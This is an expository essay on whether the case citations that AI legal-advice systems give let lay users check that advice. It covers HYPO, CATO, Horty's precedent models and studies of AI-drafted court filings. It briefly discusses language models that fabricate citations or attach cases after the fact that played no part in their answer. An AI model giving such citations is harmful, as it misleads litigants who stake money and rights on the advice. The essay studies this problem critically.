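# Cited precedents as explanations of AI legal advice, and whether users can check them

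## Cited precedents as an explanation, and what checking them involves

Some computer systems that give legal advice explain their answers by citing earlier court cases. For example, a system might say that a landlord must return a deposit because a court ordered it in a similar dispute. Lawyers explain their own advice in much the same way, and researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built programs that follow this pattern since the 1980s. Language models now offer such explanations to anyone who types in a legal question. These explanations appeal to lay users, people without legal training who bring their own legal problems to the system, because court decisions are public. A lay user can in principle look up the cited case and check whether the advice holds. How far she can do so in practice is less clear, and depends first on how courts use earlier cases.

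### Precedent, holding, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is a decided court case that serves as a reason for deciding a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes the strict use of precedent, in which a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, in which the cases are only similar. No two disputes share all their facts, so "the same" must mean the same in legally relevant respects, and lawyers often disagree about which those are.

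Later courts may be bound to follow only a decision's holding, which is roughly the ruling on which the outcome depended. Judges also comment on side issues and hypothetical facts, and these remarks (obiter dicta) can persuade a later court but cannot bind it. A sentence quoted accurately from a real judgment may therefore not be binding. Judges seldom label the holding, so a reader has to work it out from the facts, the question before the court and the reasons. The reader also has to check which court decided the case, because a higher court's holding binds the courts below it, while a decision from another state usually has only persuasive weight.

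A court can avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means showing that it differs from the present case in a way that justifies a different result. If an earlier court excused a tenant who withheld rent because the heating had failed in January, a later court may decline to excuse one whose heating failed in July. The January case remains good law. A court with enough authority can go further and overrule a precedent by declaring its holding wrong, and the holding then ceases to be law. The text of the old judgment doesn't change, so someone who reads only that text can't tell that it was overruled.

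So a judge who cites a case may not be relying on it. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) sorted the precedents cited by judges in a collection of human rights cases. They counted a precedent as applied if its outcome matched that of the later case, and as distinguished if it did not. They counted 193 of the 2,501 cited cases as distinguished. Matching outcomes is a crude test, since a judge may cite a case with the same outcome for a minor procedural point, but it gives an idea of the proportions.

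All of this describes common-law countries such as England, the United States and India, where a single decision can bind later courts. In civil-law countries such as France, courts look first to the codes. Past decisions there are mostly persuasive rather than binding, and they carry the most weight when a long line of them agrees.

### Three kinds of legal-advice system

The oldest systems reason over coded cases. People read each decision and record its legally relevant features by hand, and the program compares them with the features of a new dispute. Two examples are HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland in the 1980s, and CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue. Each system can cite only the decided cases it stores, which are called its case base.

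Outcome-prediction models learn from thousands of past cases. Given a description of the facts, they estimate the probability that a court will find, say, a breach of a particular article of a human rights convention. Such a model produces no citations by itself. The usual ways of explaining it highlight words, sentences or paragraphs in the facts that raised or lowered the prediction. Valvoda and Cotterell propose explaining a prediction by the past cases that influenced it. They argue that no accepted legal theory describes how individual words affect the outcome of a case, whereas lawyers already have a method of reasoning from one whole case to another.

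The legal AI that most lay users now encounter is a language model that cites cases. It writes an answer in ordinary prose and attaches case names, which sometimes come from its training and sometimes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches documents for the model to base its answer on.

### Lay users who take AI-drafted claims to court

People without lawyers already act on what these models write. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and RegLab looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that the share of examined Santa Clara County complaints with these signs rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026)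 gives the same proportion for Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. The rise was steepest among people who represent themselves. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of complaints from attorneys, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

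The percentages depend heavily on method. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats stock phrases, which makes AI text hard to detect. The Stanford team found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on its settings. The team calibrated its tools on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations, so AI use was close to certain. It then estimated how many complaints were more like those filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. The team considers its estimates conservative, which seems right because a careful AI-assisted draft may look little like the careless ones that judges flagged.

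Federal courts show the same trend at a lower level. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented people had long accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, and that their share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of some 2.8 million filings, reports a rise from 11.33% to 16.94%. Shah and Levy also ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints and found that the share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* includes the objection that the benchmark behind this detector contained no legal text, and that such tools wrongly flag people who write English as a second language. But the detector raised only one false alarm in 800 checks on complaints from before the AI period, which answers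 much of this objection. If it missed any AI text, the 18% figure would be too low. Shah and Levy present their work as descriptive and do not claim to have shown that language models caused the extra filings.

Self-represented litigants are filing more, but they still win fewer than 1% of their federal cases, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The same article reports a University of Miami finding that 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI text ended in dismissal, against 53.6% of those without. AI did not necessarily make the complaints worse, because a tool that makes filing easier will also draw in weaker claims.

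These figures show that large numbers of people now bring AI-drafted claims to court, with their own money and rights at stake, but they don't measure how often litigants opened the cases a model had cited to them. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, thinks AI could improve complaints from people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. But invented cases are only part of his worry. Focal News quotes him as saying that a model might fabricate nothing and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon."

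### How the system got there, and why anyone should agree

People want two things from an explanation of legal advice. They may want a true account of which inputs and past cases led the system to its answer, so that different inputs or cases would have led to a different answer. Or they may want a justification, a good reason to accept the answer regardless of how the system reached it.

A system can cite good legal authority for an answer without accurately reporting how it produced that answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a language model answers "yes" because the question contains phrases that tend to appear in successful claims, and only then finds a case that fits. The case may be excellent authority, and a lawyer who reads it may be right to accept the answer, even though the case played no part in producing it. If a prediction model instead relied on the name of the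 plaintiff's home town, an explanation reporting this would be accurate but would not give anyone a reason to sue.

Courts are mostly concerned with justification. An appeal court asks whether the trial judge's written reasons support the order, and does not usually ask what first inclined the judge to make it.

Valvoda and Cotterell want the same list of cited cases to serve two purposes. Lawyers answer for the advice they give, so they must be able to double-check what a system provides, which requires the cited cases to support the answer. Valvoda and Cotterell also want lawyers to be able to inspect the model's reasoning, which requires the cases to be the ones that influenced the prediction. A list could meet either requirement and fail the other. Unlike lay users, judges and lawyers already know how to reason from old cases to new ones, so, according to the paper, they need no extra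 training to use such explanations.

### The manufacturer's question

The following dispute and the precedent in it are invented. A small manufacturer showed her design to a buyer during negotiations. The buyer had signed a non-disclosure agreement but now sells an identical product. She would claim that the buyer misused a trade secret, which is valuable business information that its owner has taken care to keep secret. CATO describes such disputes using factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side. Three factors fit her story.

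| Factor | What happened | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | She disclosed the design in negotiations | Defendant (the buyer) |
| F4 | The buyer agreed not to disclose it | Plaintiff (the manufacturer) |
| F18 | The buyer's product is identical | Plaintiff (the manufacturer) |

She asks a legal-advice system whether she can win. The system answers "yes" and cites case A, in which the plaintiff had also disclosed a secret in negotiations (F1) and won because of a non-disclosure agreement (F4).

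Trade-secret claims are not typical of lay litigation. Shah and Levy found that self-representation grew mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, and hardly at all in fields like patent infringement. But HYPO and CATO both generated arguments about trade secrets, so the manufacturer's question is within the scope of both the old programs and the new models.

### From a citation to a check on the advice

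The claim that citations let her check the answer is really an argument with five premises:

1. The answer depended on the cited case.
2. The case exists, supports the claim that the system attached to it, and is still law.
3. The case resembles the user's own in the respects that decided it.
4. No omitted case points more strongly the other way.
5. The user can establish these things, and does.

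Therefore the citations let the user tell sound advice from unsound.

Advice should count as sound if the law as it stands supports it on the user's actual facts. A user can receive sound advice and still lose, for example because a witness forgets or a document goes missing.

Premises 2 to 4 concern the advice. For the manufacturer, premise 2 requires that a court really decided case A, that its holding concerns secrets disclosed under a non-disclosure agreement, and that no later court has overruled it. Checking premise 3 involves comparing her agreement with the one in case A. If that agreement covered everything the parties discussed and hers covers only written drawings, a judge might distinguish case A from hers. Premise 4 fails if, for instance, the highest court of her state has since ruled for a buyer on facts closer to hers. A good lawyer could settle all three premises in a law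 library without knowing what kind of system produced the advice.

Premise 1 is about the system, so the manufacturer can't check it in a law library. If she knows that premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, she has good grounds to accept the "yes" however the system arrived at it. Premise 1 matters most when a check fails. Suppose she discovers that a higher court has overruled case A. If the answer depended on case A, it has lost its support, and she should stop relying on it. If the system added case A afterwards, the answer came from something else that she has never seen, and her discovery doesn't affect that, so she still doesn't know what to make of the advice.

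A user can tell sound advice from unsound only if the checks pass when the advice is good, at least one fails when it is bad, and the user notices the failure. A manufacturer who checks only that case A exists will accept good and bad advice alike, as long as the case is real.

Premise 5 is about her, and it has two parts, because a person may be able to check a citation but not do it, or may try and misread the judgment. The premise matters a great deal if the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld are right that explanations help people only when people can use them to verify the answer. Some courts already require part of what premise 5 describes. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule from the state's judges that requires attorneys and people who represent themselves to independently verify any AI-produced citations and legal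 authorities they file. Those who don't may face sanctions that can end the case.

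## Dimensions and factors: how HYPO and CATO argue from cases

HYPO and CATO build their arguments directly from decided cases, so their output depends on the cases they cite. Both programs work only in American trade-secret law, where a plaintiff must show that she had a trade secret and that the defendant obtained or used it wrongly.

HYPO, named after hypothetical cases, came first. According to IAAIL, the international association for AI and law, Edwina Rissland spent the early 1980s studying the hypotheticals that law teachers put to their students. She and Kevin Ashley first reported on HYPO in 1984.

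### From facts to dimensions

A HYPO user describes a dispute by filling in a fixed set of slots for the parties, their products and what each side knew. The program then checks which dimensions in its library apply. A dimension is an aspect of a case that can take a range of values, from favouring one side to favouring the other. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) uses the disclosure of secrets as an example. Its prerequisite is that the plaintiff disclosed the secret to someone. Its "focal slot" holds the fact that makes the case stronger or weaker, here the number of outsiders who learned the secret. The dimension also has a direction, since each additional outsider weakens the plaintiff's position.

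Only some of HYPO's thirteen dimensions are sliding scales. The dimension for security measures has eight steps, from minimal precautions to non-disclosure agreements with employees, while the one for disclosure during negotiations with the defendant is yes-or-no. A few dimensions can help only one side. For example, the plaintiff has a strong point if the defendant bribed someone, but the defendant gains nothing if there was no bribe.

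Ashley and Rissland work through a real dispute, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*, which a federal court in Illinois decided in 1971. Crown made hydraulic power packs for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of stealing the design. Crown had sold packs to five shops, and one of its employees had told Kawneer about them. Only one dimension, the disclosure of secrets, fully applies. Three others are near misses, meaning that some but not all of their prerequisites hold. One near miss, on restricted disclosures, would help Crown if the outsiders had promised to keep the secret, but nothing in the facts suggests that they did.

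### Ranking the precedents

HYPO next retrieves the cases that share dimensions with the new dispute, counting near misses, and arranges them in a claim lattice. This diagram has the new dispute at the top and places the precedents below it according to which dimensions they share with it. Precedent P is more on point than precedent Q if P shares with the dispute every dimension that Q shares and at least one more. In symbols, S(Q) ⊂ S(P), where S(P) is the set of dimensions that P shares with the dispute.

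In *USM v. Marson Fastener*, another dispute that Ashley ran through HYPO, one precedent shares three dimensions with the dispute and a second shares two. Counting shared dimensions would rank the first precedent higher, but HYPO ranks neither above the other because the second's two dimensions are not both among the first's three. This rule means the program doesn't have to weigh a bribe against a careless disclosure, but it often leaves HYPO with several best precedents that favor different outcomes.

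The most on-point cases are the precedents nearest the top, except any placed there because of a near miss. For *Crown*, HYPO finds two, *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* and *Midland-Ross v. Yokana*. In both, the plaintiff had disclosed its secret to outsiders, and the defendant won. The plaintiff won in *Data General*, which is also close to the top, but the outsiders in that case had promised confidentiality, which is only a near miss in *Crown*. HYPO therefore marks *Data General* as a potential best case for Crown.

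### Three-ply arguments and hypotheticals

HYPO uses the lattice to generate a three-ply argument, in which one side cites a case, the other side responds and the first side rebuts. When arguing for Kawneer, it cites the two Midland-Ross cases, in which the defendants won because the plaintiffs had disclosed their secrets, just as Crown did.

The response for Crown distinguishes *Sunbeam* on the dimension that the two cases share, because the plaintiff in *Sunbeam* had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only a handful (Ashley and Rissland's text gives five, their sample output seven). It also cites *Data General* as a counterexample, a comparable precedent that the other side won. The plaintiff there won after disclosures to 6,000 outsiders, so a large number of disclosures can't by itself defeat a claim. In rebuttal, HYPO distinguishes *Data General* for Kawneer on the ground that those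 6,000 outsiders had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

HYPO then proposes a version of *Crown* in which the outsiders had promised confidentiality. The near-miss dimension now applies, and *Data General* moves above both Midland-Ross cases in the lattice. When HYPO replays the argument, Crown's response is much stronger, because the best precedent overall is now one that a plaintiff won. Someone in Crown's position could use this information by searching the files for signed agreements. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley 1988) also describes using hypotheticals to test how much a position would weaken if a damaging fact came to light or a helpful one could not be proved.

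There is some evidence that HYPO picked sensible cases. The court that decided *Crown* relied on *Sunbeam*, which HYPO had also selected for the defendant. Ashley checked the program's arguments against the judges' opinions in four cases, including *Crown*, and concluded that HYPO compared favourably with judges and attorneys. But four comparisons by the program's own author cannot establish how often HYPO would miss the precedent that mattered to a court.

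### The Lynchburg Lemonade case

Researchers have used the same dispute for decades to explain these arguments. Tony Mason invented a cocktail he called Lynchburg Lemonade and served it in his tavern. He disclosed the recipe while negotiating with a sales agent of the Jack Daniel distillery, and the agent knew it was a secret formula (Desai and Ashley, 2002, *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations*). The distillery then marketed the same kind of drink and paid Mason nothing.

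Heng Zheng's chapter in Castagna, Mosca and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses CATO's factors to compare *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* with two precedents, *Yokana*, which the defendant won, and *American Precision*, which the plaintiff won.

| Factor | Favours | *Mason* | *Yokana* | *American Precision* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Plaintiff disclosed the secret in negotiations | Defendant | yes | | |
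| F6 Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | yes | | |
| F7 An employee brought the plaintiff's tools to the defendant | Plaintiff | | yes | yes |
| F10 Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant | | yes | |
| F15 Plaintiff's product was unique | Plaintiff | yes | | |
| F16 Others could work out the secret from the product | Defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| F21 Defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | yes | | yes |

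The three-ply argument runs as follows.

1. The distillery cites *Yokana*. In both cases, others could work out the secret by examining the product (F16), and the defendant in *Yokana* won.
2. Mason distinguishes *Yokana*. He took security measures (F6), his product was unique (F15) and the distillery knew that the recipe was confidential (F21), and none of this held in *Yokana*. The *Yokana* plaintiff had also disclosed its secret to outsiders (F10), which Mason had not. He then cites *American Precision* as a counterexample. It shares F16 and F21 with his case, whereas *Yokana* shares only F16, so it is more on point.
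3. The distillery distinguishes *American Precision*. An employee there had brought the plaintiff's tools to the defendant (F7), which didn't happen to Mason. And Mason gave his recipe away in negotiations (F1), which the plaintiff in *American Precision* did not do.

The argument ends there without deciding between the two sides. The Alabama court decided for Mason. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, quotes the part of the opinion that deals with F16. The judges weighed the ease of copying the drink along with the other evidence, and treated it as something that could not defeat the claim on its own. The court therefore addressed the point on which the distillery's argument rests in the example, but it used other precedents to do so, including one about Kentucky Fried Chicken. A program that stored only *Yokana* and *American Precision* could not have found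 those precedents.

### CATO's factors and their hierarchy

Aleven and Ashley simplified HYPO's coding to make CATO suitable for teaching. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, and 148 cases, compared with 33 in HYPO. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side. CATO therefore doesn't record whether a secret was disclosed to five outsiders or 6,000. The person coding the case decides whether the disclosures amount to F10, and the program treats all disclosures coded that way alike.

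The absence of a factor doesn't normally help the other side. Security measures are the exception, and CATO covers them with two factors, one for adequate measures (F6) and one for none (F19). A plaintiff who took some precautions, but not adequate ones, may have neither factor.

CATO links these factors to the issues a court has to resolve. The links form a factor hierarchy, with the issues at the top, the 26 factors at the bottom and more abstract factors in between. For example, an agreement not to disclose (F4) is a reason to find that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement, and a waiver by the plaintiff (F23) is a reason to find that they had none. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) groups most of the factors under five issues.

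| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | F8 competitive advantage, F15 unique product | F16 can be reverse-engineered, F20 known to competitors, F24 obtainable elsewhere, F27 disclosed in a public forum |
| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | F4 agreement not to disclose, F6 security measures, F12 restricted disclosures to outsiders | F10 disclosures to outsiders, F19 no security measures |
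| Did the defendant use improper means? | F2 bribed employee, F7 brought tools, F14 restricted materials, F22 invasive techniques, F26 deception | F17 independent development, F25 actual reverse engineering |
| Did the defendant use the information? | F7 brought tools, F8 competitive advantage, F14 restricted materials, F18 identical products | F17 independent development, F25 actual reverse engineering |
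| Was there a confidential relationship? | F4 agreement not to disclose, F13 noncompetition agreement, F21 knew it was confidential | F1 disclosure in negotiations, F23 waiver of confidentiality |

The grouping leaves out three defendant factors: the departing employee's role as sole developer (F3), a nonspecific agreement (F5), and "vertical knowledge" (F11), which HYPO contrasts with technical knowledge. Some factors bear on two issues, and researchers disagree about where a few belong. Bench-Capon lists security measures under the value of the information as well as under secrecy, because the court in *Mason* seemed to accept them as an answer to the point that the information was easy to copy.

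### What counts as a distinction

Most differences between two cases are useless to a lawyer who wants to argue that a precedent should not apply. In CATO, a distinction is a difference that makes the new case weaker than the precedent for the side that won the precedent. Either the precedent has a factor favouring its winner that the new case lacks, or the new case has a factor favouring the other side that the precedent lacks.

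The definition is easy to write with sets. Let P⁺ be the factors in the precedent that favour its winner, and P⁻ the factors in it that favour the loser. Let C⁺ and C⁻ be the factors in the new case that favour the same two sides. The distinctions are then

(P⁺ \ C⁺) ∪ (C⁻ \ P⁻),

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Every other unshared factor makes the new case stronger for the side citing the precedent, so an opponent who mentions it is helping the other side.

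Desai and Ashley's students had to apply this to *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which Mason might cite because the plaintiff won. Seven factors appear in only one of the two cases. Four of them are distinctions that the distillery can use. Boeing had a non-disclosure agreement with the defendant (F4), had restricted its disclosures to outsiders (F12) and could show that the defendant used restricted materials (F14), and Mason had none of these advantages. Mason's recipe was also open to reverse engineering (F16), unlike Boeing's information. The other three factors favour Mason. His drink was unique (F15), the distillery's product was identical to his (F18), and, unlike Boeing, he hadn't disclosed his secret to outsiders (F10).

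Under the same test, the buyer cannot distinguish the manufacturer's case from case A. Both cases include the disclosure (F1) and the agreement (F4), and hers adds only the identical product (F18), which favours her.

According to Desai and Ashley, professors find that law students often understand distinctions only superficially. Students spot facts that differ without asking which side each difference favours, so they make arguments that hurt their own client. A lay user who reads a cited case could make the same mistake. She might reject a good precedent because of a difference that strengthens her position, or dismiss a difference that a judge would find decisive. Researchers now give language models the same kind of exercise in distinguishing cases.

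### Emphasising and downplaying a distinction

Once one side has found a distinction, CATO uses the factor hierarchy to argue for each side about how much it matters. To downplay the distinction, the program moves up from the factor to a more abstract one and looks below it for another factor that can make up for the difference. If it finds none nearby, the opponent can emphasise the distinction by arguing that the cases differ on a whole legal question, not just on a detail.

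Bench-Capon illustrates downplaying a distinction with two invented cases. The plaintiff won the first partly because the defendant had used deception (F26). In the second, the defendant had not used deception but had bribed an employee (F2). Both are improper means, so bribery can substitute for deception, which makes the distinction between the cases much less important. A factor can also cancel one that favours the other side. If the plaintiff told outsiders the secret (F10) but bound them to secrecy (F12), the restriction may cancel the disclosure. Substitution and cancellation are more persuasive when the two factors are closer in the hierarchy, so an unrelated strength would be a much poorer substitute for deception.

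In *Mason*, the distillery's strongest objection to *American Precision* was that an employee there had brought tools across (F7). On Bench-Capon and Atkinson's grouping, F7 bears on two issues, whether the defendant used the information and whether it used improper means. Mason can downplay the distinction on the first issue, because the distillery's identical product (F18) also suggests use. He has no factor for improper means, so the distillery can emphasise that the plaintiff in *American Precision* had evidence of underhand conduct and he did not. Mason would have to reply that he doesn't need to show improper means, because a defendant who uses information in breach of a confidential relationship is also liable.

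The distillery's other objection was that Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations (F1). CATO answers this differently, by citing a favourable case to show that the weakness isn't fatal. Bench-Capon and Atkinson mention a suitable case, *National Instrument Labs v. Hycel* (1979), in which the plaintiff had also disclosed its information in negotiations, but the defendant knew that it was confidential. The case counts as a precedent for finding a confidential relationship on those facts.

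### How much training students needed

CATO's designers, Aleven and Ashley, tested it in a three-week trial in a legal writing course for first-year students at the University of Pittsburgh. The results, published in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (1997), are early evidence of how much training people need to judge arguments from cases. Some students used CATO, while a control group learned in small groups from a highly experienced instructor. The CATO students improved significantly in basic skills, about as much as the control group, but were less well prepared to write a legal memo.

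The graders also marked CATO's own answers without knowing that they came from a program. CATO scored among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo. Aleven and Ashley, in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, acknowledge that CATO's model leaves out background knowledge that students have to learn to apply themselves. Even perfect skill at comparing lists of factors may therefore not be enough to advise a client.

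Desai and Ashley ran a second experiment in the summer of 2000 with 45 undergraduates who had been admitted to law school. The students worked in pairs for eight two-hour sessions over about a month. In the first six sessions, everyone learned the factors and CATO's tools for making arguments. The two groups' training differed only in the last two sessions, which taught students how to distinguish cases. One group used the original CATO, which shows good and bad examples and explains them. The other used CATO-Dial, in which the student plays the television lawyer Perry Mason in a simulated courtroom. When a student relied on a difference that helped the other side, the opposing lawyer attacked it, the judge agreed with him, and Mason's assistant whispered a hint.

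The director of the law school's legal writing programme graded most of the final test from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written which answers. The experimenters used a fixed scoring scheme for the question that tested recall. The two groups did about equally well on the questions that repeated what students had practised. On a question about fair use in copyright, which the students had not studied, the courtroom group averaged 6.4 and the other group 2.0, a statistically significant difference.

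The result is fragile because only 22 of the 45 students finished the necessary work, 15 in the courtroom group and 7 in the other. With most of one group missing, those who finished in each group may differ in motivation or ability as well as in how they learned.

Another question, in which students critiqued someone else's argument, comes closer to what a lay user has to do. The courtroom group averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the other group 2.1. On the two questions where the same students made their own arguments, the group averages were between 6.2 and 7.1. The questions may not have been equally hard, and nobody gave the critique question to untrained people. Still, these future law students did poorly at finding fault with a case argument after up to sixteen hours of instruction.

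The students also had help that the manufacturer would lack. CATO had already reduced each stored case to a short list of factors and marked which side each factor favoured. Aleven's *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation* describes the program as removing some of the distracting complexity from the students' task. A lay user reading a full judgment has to find the relevant facts first.

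### Adding a prediction

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides without predicting who will win. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley added prediction in a later program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). IBP first uses the factors to decide which side is ahead on each issue. It then combines the issues under a fixed rule that the plaintiff wins if the information was valuable and she kept it secret, and if the defendant either used improper means or used the information in breach of a confidential relationship. On 184 trade-secret cases, IBP predicted 91.8% of the outcomes correctly and abstained once. Versions of CATO and HYPO adapted for prediction scored 77% and 67.9%, largely because they abstained on 22 and 50 cases. When the HYPO version answered, it was right 93.3% of the time. People had coded these cases from published opinions, in which judges describe the facts after deciding the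 outcome. A user who codes a dispute before trial should probably expect less accuracy.

### Why these programs count as transparent

A HYPO or CATO argument shows how the program reached its output, because the program only compares coded cases by stated rules, so nobody has to investigate separately whether it relied on the cases it cites. If someone deletes *American Precision* from the case base and runs *Mason* again, the counterexample in *Mason* disappears. A user who learns that a court has overruled a cited case can therefore remove that case and see what is left of the argument.

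HYPO and CATO also guard against one-sided answers by generating the opponent's reply, including the best counterexample in the case base and the distinctions an opposing lawyer would draw. A program that only supported its conclusion could show Mason *Boeing* and stop. With the reply, the user can start to check whether the precedent fits her case and whether a stronger one supports the other side.

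The transparency begins only after someone has coded the facts, though. In CATO, a person decides which factors apply to a case before the program starts, a step called factor ascription. Bench-Capon and Atkinson point out that deciding whether a plaintiff's precautions were adequate takes judgment, and that researchers have paid less attention to this step than to the others. Suppose the manufacturer's non-disclosure agreement covers only written drawings, and she showed the buyer a physical model. If the coder decides that the agreement doesn't count as F4, F4 changes from a similarity with case A to a distinction against her. The program would display that distinction correctly, but not the coder's reasons for leaving F4 out.

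### What the approach costs

Much of the work is in coding the cases. Someone with legal training has to read every decision and assign its factors, and experts don't always agree. Zheng codes *Mason* with five factors, while Desai and Ashley add a sixth for the identical product (F18). Mason could use F18 to downplay the missing tools, so he loses that reply under Zheng's coding. One passage in Zheng's chapter also swaps the winners of *Yokana* and *American Precision*, and the same slip in a case base would lead the program to cite each case for the wrong side. Bench-Capon warns that his own coding "should not be relied on in a court of law." Brüninghaus and Ashley tried to automate the coding with SMILE, a program that read case texts and assigned the factors, but it performed much worse than IBP.

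Hand coding also keeps the case base small, and CATO has only 148 cases. Thirteen factors on each side can form 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations, which gives about 67 million ways to set one side's factors against the other's. One precedent can settle many weaker versions of the same conflict, but most combinations will still have no case that decides them. When the program finds no strong counterexample, the user learns only that none of the 148 cases is one. Somebody must also keep the collection up to date, because a case stays in it after a court overrules it.

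Applying HYPO's ideas to a new area of law requires analysing a new set of cases. Rissland and her students did this for the tax deduction for home offices and again for personal bankruptcy. HYPO and CATO could not help a tenant with a question about a deposit.

The users also needed training. HYPO presents its arguments with case citations in the form legal scholarship demands, and CATO was a tool for law students. Ashley observes that people judge an adviser partly by whether he can present an argument in the traditional form, and that they can evaluate the argument itself only as far as they know the field's standards. A lay user knows few of those standards, so a well-formed case argument may impress her even if it is weak.

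Finally, HYPO and CATO leave the decision to the user. Ashley writes that in law there are "no right answers", only competing arguments, and he designed HYPO accordingly. HYPO does give a rough sense of how strong a side's case is. In *Crown*, for instance, all the most on-point precedents favoured the defendant, which Ashley and Rissland read as a sign of a strong defence. But in CATO, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson note, the user has to decide which side the factors favour on balance. Lawyers make that kind of judgment every day. The manufacturer, who wanted to know whether she could win, would get the arguments each side's lawyer might make but wouldn't learn which of them a judge is likely to accept.

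## When past cases force an answer

Sometimes every difference between a precedent and a new case strengthens the side that the precedent favors. The other side then has no good reply, and a court that follows precedent must decide the new case the same way. The philosopher John Horty used this idea to build a formal theory of precedential constraint, that is, of when a set of decided cases compels a result. In 2011 he set out two versions, the result model and the reason model.

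### The result model

The result model captures a fortiori reasoning, in which a side that won a weaker case must win a stronger one. Suppose side s won a precedent. The precedent forces a new case for s when two conditions hold:

1. Every factor for s in the precedent is also in the new case.
2. Every factor against s in the new case was also in the precedent.

A precedent decided for side s forces the same result in a new case exactly when P⁺ ⊆ N⁺ and N⁻ ⊆ P⁻. Here P⁺ and P⁻ are the precedent's factors for and against s, N⁺ and N⁻ are the new case's, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Prakken proves in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that this condition holds exactly when the losing side has no distinction under CATO's test.

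The buyer can't distinguish case A, so it forces a decision for the manufacturer. The manufacturer has the agreement (F4), and only the disclosure (F1) counts against her. Her case also has the identical product (F18), which case A lacked, so a judge who found for the buyer would be rejecting a stronger case than the one that won in case A.

One new fact can undo this. If the buyer shows that anyone could work out the design by examining the product (F16), the second condition fails, because case A had no such factor. The manufacturer could still win. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a third kind of answer, in which either decision would be consistent with past cases and the judge may develop the law in either direction.

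This third answer will be common. In *Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) think it unrealistic to expect enough precedents for the result model to give much guidance.

### The reason model

The winner of a case often has more factors in her favour than she needs. In the reason model, the court may have relied on only a subset R of those factors, and only the factors in R have to appear in the new case. The first condition therefore becomes R ⊆ N⁺. The second condition is unchanged, because the court found that R outweighed everything on the losing side but did not consider whether R would outweigh any additional factors.

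Case C is another invented precedent. The plaintiff had a non-disclosure agreement (F4) and had taken security measures (F6), but she had disclosed her secret in negotiations (F1). She won, and the court relied on the agreement alone.

| Precedent | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Court relied on | Forces the manufacturer's win under the result model? | Under the reason model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
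| Case A | F4 | F1 | F4 | Yes | Yes |
| Case C | F4, F6 | F1 | F4 | No, she lacks F6 | Yes |

Horty reads each decision as a ranking of reasons. The court in case C relied on F4 alone, so it ranked F4 above F1, and F4 combined with any other plaintiff factor must also rank above F1. A judge who found for the buyer would rank F1 above F4 and F18 combined, which contradicts case C. A case base is inconsistent when it ranks the same two reasons both ways. A result is forced when any other decision would make a consistent case base inconsistent.

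Horty and Bench-Capon's *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* connects this with the traditional view that precedents lay down rules. Case C gives the rule that a plaintiff with a non-disclosure agreement wins, but the rule is defeasible, meaning a court may depart from it when the new case has a point for the defendant that case C lacked.

### Finding out what the court relied on

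Anyone who accepts the lists of factors can check the result model by comparing them. The reason model also requires the user to know which reason the court gave. The lists are the same whichever reason it gave, so somebody has to read the judgment. If the judge in case C wrote that the agreement was enough by itself, the case forces a win for the manufacturer. If he wrote that the agreement and the security measures together showed how carefully the plaintiff had guarded her secret, the reason is F4 and F6, and the case forces nothing for a plaintiff who lacks F6.

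Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge that finding the reason for a decision takes close analysis and that readers may disagree about it. Some judgments give several reasons. Adam Rigoni, who has proposed changes to Horty's theory, cites *Newport Yacht Basin*, a dispute over attorney's fees in which the trial judge gave three grounds and considered each sufficient. It's easy to record all three as separate reasons. A judgment that gives no clear reason is harder to handle. Morello and Ciabattoni point out in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* that the reason model works only where judges state their reasons.

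So the model that a lay user could check more easily also settles her question less often. To benefit from the reason model, she has to do something close to identifying a holding.
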